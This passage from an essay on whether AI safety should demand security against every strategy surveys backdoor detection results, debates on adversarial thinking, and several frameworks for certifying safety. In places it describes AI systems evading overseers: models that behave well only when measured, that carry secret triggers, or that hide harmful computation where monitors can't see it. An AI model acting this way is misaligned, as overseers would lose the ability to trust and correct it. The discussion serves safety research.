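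The comparison doesn't work for generative tasks, because an input can have many correct answers. Two good models asked for a poem will write different poems, so a difference between the poems isn't a sign of error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that certain advanced forms of encryption, digital signatures and short proofs exist.

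The inputs in this task have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to one input is a harder input. An attacker can therefore keep feeding the model its own answers until one is too hard for it to solve. Half of the ordinary inputs are encrypted, so the attacker encrypts the hard problem too, and no efficient detector can tell it from an ordinary input. The developer can mitigate the attack without recognising the hard problem, by collecting some extra training examples that the attacker hasn't seen and answering every input with a slightly stronger model.

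If the original model was trained on K examples, the extra data amounts to about √K examples, ignoring constants, or roughly 1,000 for a model trained on a million. The defence works against attackers who use far fewer than K examples. Detection fails even if the attacker uses only a constant number of examples and the detector can use any polynomial number.

The task is artificial, and the result shows only that the two kinds of defence are not always equivalent. It also assumes an honest developer who wants the model to work. Gluch and Goldwasser note that if the developer may have planted a backdoor, the two are not clearly equivalent even for classification.

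## Is security against every strategy the right demand to make of an AI system?

The results on undetectable backdoors concern the worst model anyone could build. A developer has to decide whether to plan for that model or for the one that ordinary training is likely to produce. Alignment researchers have disagreed about this for years. Part of the confusion is that "worst case" can refer to the input a model receives, the strategy it follows, or the kind of model that training produces.

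### The case for planning for the worst

An optimizer searches for weaknesses, so a patch writer with its own goals may find the one patch in a million that would get a serious flaw past the reviewer. Rain doesn't search a bridge for its weakest rivet, so a flaw that matters only under an unusual load may never cause harm. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of ten smart people checking an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks, and predicts that the AI will find something they miss. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents in their tests had taken unauthorised routes to their goals.

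Improvements that make a system more useful may not make it more secure. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares an AI system to prisoners who do maintenance work. If the guards start watching one office block, the work there improves, but prisoners planning to dig a tunnel there can dig it in another block instead. Similarly, a tool that explains part of a network's computation helps developers correct that part, but harmful computation could continue in the parts they still can't read.

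Testing also tends to miss the rarest failures, which then appear after deployment. As a simple model, suppose the first kind of failure takes two seconds of running to find, and each later kind takes twice as long as the previous one. Testing one copy for a year finds about 24 kinds. If the company then runs a million copies for a year, about 20 more kinds will appear. Developers can correct most failures after seeing them once, but that is too late if the first occurrence is a catastrophe.

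Paul Christiano gives another reason in *My research methodology*. Most potential methods for stopping an AI from strategically deceiving its developers depend on what future neural networks will learn and how they will change as they grow, which nobody knows. He therefore looks for training methods that would work however those facts turn out, and rejects a method if he can tell a plausible story in which it fails. This standard is demanding but weaker than cryptography's, because it covers only the stories researchers can think of.

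### Where would the adversary come from?

Quintin Pope thinks the comparison with security is misleading. His essay *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* responds to Yudkowsky's view that alignment needs the mindset of computer security. Pope points out that most fields do without that mindset, as does raising children, which he considers a closer analogy to training an AI. A finished model may face hostile users, but the training process isn't an adversary of its developers. If a defence stops 99% of new attacks, attackers adapt until it stops almost none. Training doesn't adapt in this way, so Pope considers a technique that produces good values 99% of the time very close to a full solution.

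Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary. The disagreement is about how likely training is to produce one, and whether anybody would notice. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes Christiano's argument that training could produce one without anyone intending it. Training searches through many policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would also score well, because doing the task properly is a good way to gain influence. The 99% figure would also be hard to establish, since a model in the other 1% might behave well whenever someone was measuring.

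A commenter on the same essay takes a middle position. The commenter argues that trying to secure a system against an AI far more powerful than its overseers "should be the last approach", after trying to align each generation of AI systems before building the next, limiting their power, or not building them. Developers would still need very low failure rates and a reliable way to detect an adversary as it emerges, but no powerful opponent would yet be working against the detector. The commenter assumes that AI capabilities grow gradually, and would be much less optimistic about a sudden jump. According to a reply, Yudkowsky doesn't think it would be easy to avoid building a powerful adversary, and wants safety methods that still work if developers create one by accident.

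Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that developers would add new terms to an AI's objective when they saw unforeseen bad behaviour. That works for failures people notice in time. Against a capable adversary, it has the same weakness as patching a cipher after each published attack, and the first attack may do too much damage for a fix to help.

Pope's argument is persuasive for models too weak to deceive anyone, whose failures are more like accidents than attacks. For a stronger model, an overseer needs more than the likelihood that training went well to judge whether this particular model is safe.

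### The cost in usefulness

A demand that covers every input can also rule out every useful system. One comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that the solution with the best worst case is usually unacceptable. Another argues that in machine learning it is typically impossible to find a solution that is good enough in every case. For example, if a patch reviewer can't tell some harmful patches from good ones, it can avoid accepting a harmful one only by rejecting the good ones too.

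Supporters of worst-case guarantees can reply that they only need the model to never give a catastrophic answer, and that it may still answer some inputs badly. If a model writes a clumsy patch for an unusual request, it has failed, but the company using it can tolerate that failure.

Some conflicts remain even if the AI is ideal. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, consider a user who suspects that a coworker will try to upset her and asks an AI what tactics to expect. Someone who wants to upset a coworker could ask the same question. Mattsson and colleagues model this as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which an AI with unlimited computing power gives advice. They prove that three properties can't all hold:

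- The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
- The AI doesn't know who is asking, so both players get the same advice.

The proof shows that knowing the defender's best strategy makes the attacker's easier to find. Suppose the defender can guard only one of two sites. She loses 3 if he attacks site A unguarded, 1 if he attacks site B unguarded, and nothing if he attacks the site she is guarding. Her best plan is to guard A three-quarters of the time, because she then expects to lose 3/4 whichever site he attacks. His best plan must likewise make her expected loss the same whichever site she guards. If he attacks A with probability q, she expects to lose 3q by guarding B and 1 − q by guarding A, so q is 1/4. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding which ones belong in the best plans. He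 can work that out from her plan, and then he only has to solve some linear equations.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve linear equations and every problem the defender can solve, and that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The advice makes a difference only if finding the best strategies is harder than solving linear equations. Complexity theorists generally believe that it is, but nobody has proved it.

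Defenders in cryptography usually have a secret key, but the theorem assumes that the defender has none. An AI that could encrypt its advice so that only the defender could read it would avoid the conflict. Developers can also vet users, or have the AI ask questions that a genuine victim could answer, although an attacker may be able to invent the answers.

The theorem treats helpfulness as all or nothing, but partial advice can help the defender even when the attacker hears it. In one of Mattsson and colleagues' examples, there are four equally likely situations. If both sides know which one they are in, the defender is certain to win in two of them and the attacker in the other two. Each side wins half the time whether the AI always reveals the situation or never does. If the AI reveals it only in the two situations that favour the defender, she wins three-quarters of the time.

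An AI known to be helpful can also make things worse. In another example, an attacker would leave a strong defender alone but launch a major attack on a weak one. The AI always announces that a strong defender is strong, so the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it. She would avoid this loss if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. Even a perfectly aligned adviser may therefore need to follow a fixed rule instead of doing what seems best each time.

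### Theory first or measurement first

Vaikuntanathan describes cryptography as "theory first, adversarial, maximalistic" and machine learning as "empirical, optimistic, pragmatic". Machine learning researchers have good reasons to work this way. Learning theorists once expected very large networks to memorise their training data and fail on anything new, but experiments showed they were wrong. If developers had waited for a theory of why such networks work, they probably would not have built them yet.

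Rohin Shah, quoted in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, argues that people build things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work, so better understanding of AI should make it both more useful and safer. The essay uses its prison example to reply that understanding more of a system doesn't necessarily make it harder to exploit.

Pope adds that security researchers usually know when they have broken something, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about whether a result shows a failure. This is a fair objection to copying the methods of security while nobody can define harm, and also a reason to state alignment claims precisely enough that someone could refute them.

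### What makes an assumption worth relying on

A guarantee that doesn't cover every strategy can still be valuable if it rests on a good assumption. A useful reduction replaces trust in a complicated system with trust in a simpler claim that more people have tried to refute. If the assumption is as complicated as the conclusion, the proof may still clarify the problem, but it adds little confidence.

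Vaikuntanathan and his co-authors partly meet this standard for the random-matrix compression described earlier, where an attacker could find distant points that become almost identical. They allow only points whose coordinates are small whole numbers. For example, if x and y can only be −1, 0 or 1, compressing (x, y) to 3x − 4y gives every point a different output. With many dimensions, badly compressed pairs can still exist, but finding them seems to be hard. If it is as hard as they conjecture, no efficient attacker can find a pair whose distance is distorted by more than a known factor.

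The usual cryptographic assumptions weren't enough, so the work relies on a new conjecture. The conjecture is simple to state and does not refer to neural networks, and anyone can challenge it by publishing points that the matrix compresses too much. One class of algorithms has been shown to fail to find such points. But the work dates from 2025, so the conjecture has had far less scrutiny than factoring.

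### Estimating failures too rare to observe

ARC's plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe relies on *heuristic arguments*, which give a reasoned estimate instead of a proof. Suppose a model misbehaves only when four internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a thousand. If the conditions are unrelated, the model misbehaves on one input in 10^12, too rarely for any practical test to measure. But if a single phrase triggers all four, the rate could be one in a thousand. A heuristic argument starts by treating quantities as unrelated and changes the estimate when someone points out a connection. The Alignment Project wants a formal version that a machine could check, even if no person could follow it.

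Such estimates go wrong if a model can have important connections that nobody could ever explain. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture*, which Eric Neyman of ARC proposed in 2025, formalizes the idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. It concerns reversible circuits that take 3n bits and return 3n bits, with different inputs always giving different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

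For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, about 1,000 of their outputs should end in ten zeros as well. If the outputs behaved like independent random strings, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 10^445. A circuit with this property presumably has some structure that explains it. The conjecture is that there is an efficient checker such that

- for every circuit with the property, some short explanation convinces the checker;
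- for at least 99% of random circuits, no explanation does.

An ordinary proof would be a good explanation, but some circuits with the property may have no short proof. The conjecture therefore lets the checker accept a few circuits that lack the property.

As a base assumption, the conjecture is simple and doesn't depend on any particular AI system. But it is new and hard to refute, because a critic would have to show that every possible checker fails. That is much harder than refuting a factoring assumption by publishing the factors of a number. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists, and finding one for a trained network could take far too long. The Alignment Project lists proving the conjecture as an open problem.

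### Writing the assumptions down

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators have long asked for them in industries such as nuclear power. Marie Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sketched one in 2025 for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and has been trained by debate. It makes four main claims:

1. The system has become good at debate.
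2. Being good at debate means that it is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest once in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors.

The first claim is fairly easy to test. The second depends on theorems like those for prover-estimator debate, which show that a model gains nothing on average by being dishonest, but not that dishonesty is impossible. The third, that the model will stay honest in use, is the weakest because it is almost as hard to establish as the conclusion. The fourth limits the system to tasks where a single failure is tolerable, which may be true of sabotaging an experiment but not of leaking a password.

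Writing the claims down separately helps reviewers see this, but it can also give them too much confidence. If four independent claims are each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%. The Alignment Project also warns that an AI could supply many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source.

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Developers of systems above some level of risk or capability would have to show that those systems are safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that experiments alone can't provide such evidence. Their framework combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's behaviour meets the specification within that model.

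A proof from the verifier can cover every situation that the world model includes, whatever the AI's motives. But it assumes that the world model and the specification are correct, and the quality of that assumption varies greatly with the task. For a theorem prover, the rules of logic provide both, and they are much simpler than the proofs being checked. For software that controls a pump, engineers can write down the relevant physics and test it. For an AI that advises a government, the world model would have to predict how people react, and the specification would have to define harm. Both would probably be more complicated, and less well tested, than the claim that the advice is safe.

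### From some requirements to others

In *Alignment via Generalization* (October 2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed a way to avoid writing a single specification. They describe the developer's intentions with a large collection of specific requirements, each with its own measure of failure, range of situations, and threshold for acceptable failure. They then ask whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets others from the collection.

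A self-driving car shows why they keep the requirements separate. A model that imitates human drivers can improve its average score by copying routine driving on wide roads more precisely, even if it gets worse at handling rare hazards. A separate requirement for hazards prevents better routine driving from offsetting failures such as hitting pedestrians.

Let T be the distribution from which requirements are drawn. The goal is a model h for which

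Pr[h fails a requirement drawn from T]

is as small as possible. To test a finished model, the developer draws new requirements at random and tries the model on fresh examples of each. Suppose the developer wants to know, with a 1% risk of being misled, that the model badly misses no more than 1% of requirements. If failure is scored from 0 to 1 and "badly" means exceeding the threshold by more than 0.1, it is enough for the model to pass 922 random requirements with 35 examples each.

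This certificate holds for every model, however complicated and whoever trained it, as long as the model is fixed before the developer draws the test. If the model fails and the developer retrains it, the new version needs a new test. The certificate rests on a simple, well-understood sampling argument and needs no hardness assumption.

The test measures average failure on each requirement over a range of situations, so a model that misbehaves only on one secret trigger would almost certainly pass. The result also applies only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. Certifying that the model badly misses at most one requirement in a million takes about 9.2 million requirements, and each further tenfold reduction in that rate takes ten times as many.

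Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method. It trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to requirements that earlier models failed, and then picks one of the models at random whenever the system runs. They prove that this meets all the training requirements on average if some single model could meet them all by a margin and ordinary training reliably finds good models for every weighting. A series that meets the requirements on average can still contain a bad model. The method could also take a great deal of computation. With 1,000 requirements, a margin of 0.1 and a 1% risk of failure, the theorem's bound is about 37,000 rounds of training, though fewer may be enough in practice.

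It is not yet known when training a model on some requirements leads it to meet others, or how to choose T, which has to represent what people want. A thousand near-copies of one requirement give little information about the rest, and if an AI system writes the requirements, they may overlook the same things it does. The statistics are sound, but getting from "passes requirements like these" to "does what we intend" requires an assumption about as complicated as the original problem.

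| | Behaviour covered | Limits | Main assumption | Simpler and better tested than the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | every attack | efficient attackers with the stated access | a problem such as factoring is hard | yes, though AI weakens the evidence |
| Heuristic arguments | failures over a range of inputs | an estimate, not a proof | important connections can be found and explained | simpler, but barely tested |
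| Safety case based on debate | sabotage in a particular use | the company can tolerate some errors | honesty in training continues in use | no, nearly the same claim |
| Guaranteed safe AI | everything the world model includes | what the verifier can check | the world model and specification are right | yes for narrow tasks, probably not for broad ones |
| Alignment via generalization | average failure on most requirements | a model fixed before the test | the requirements represent what people want | the statistics are, the requirements are not |
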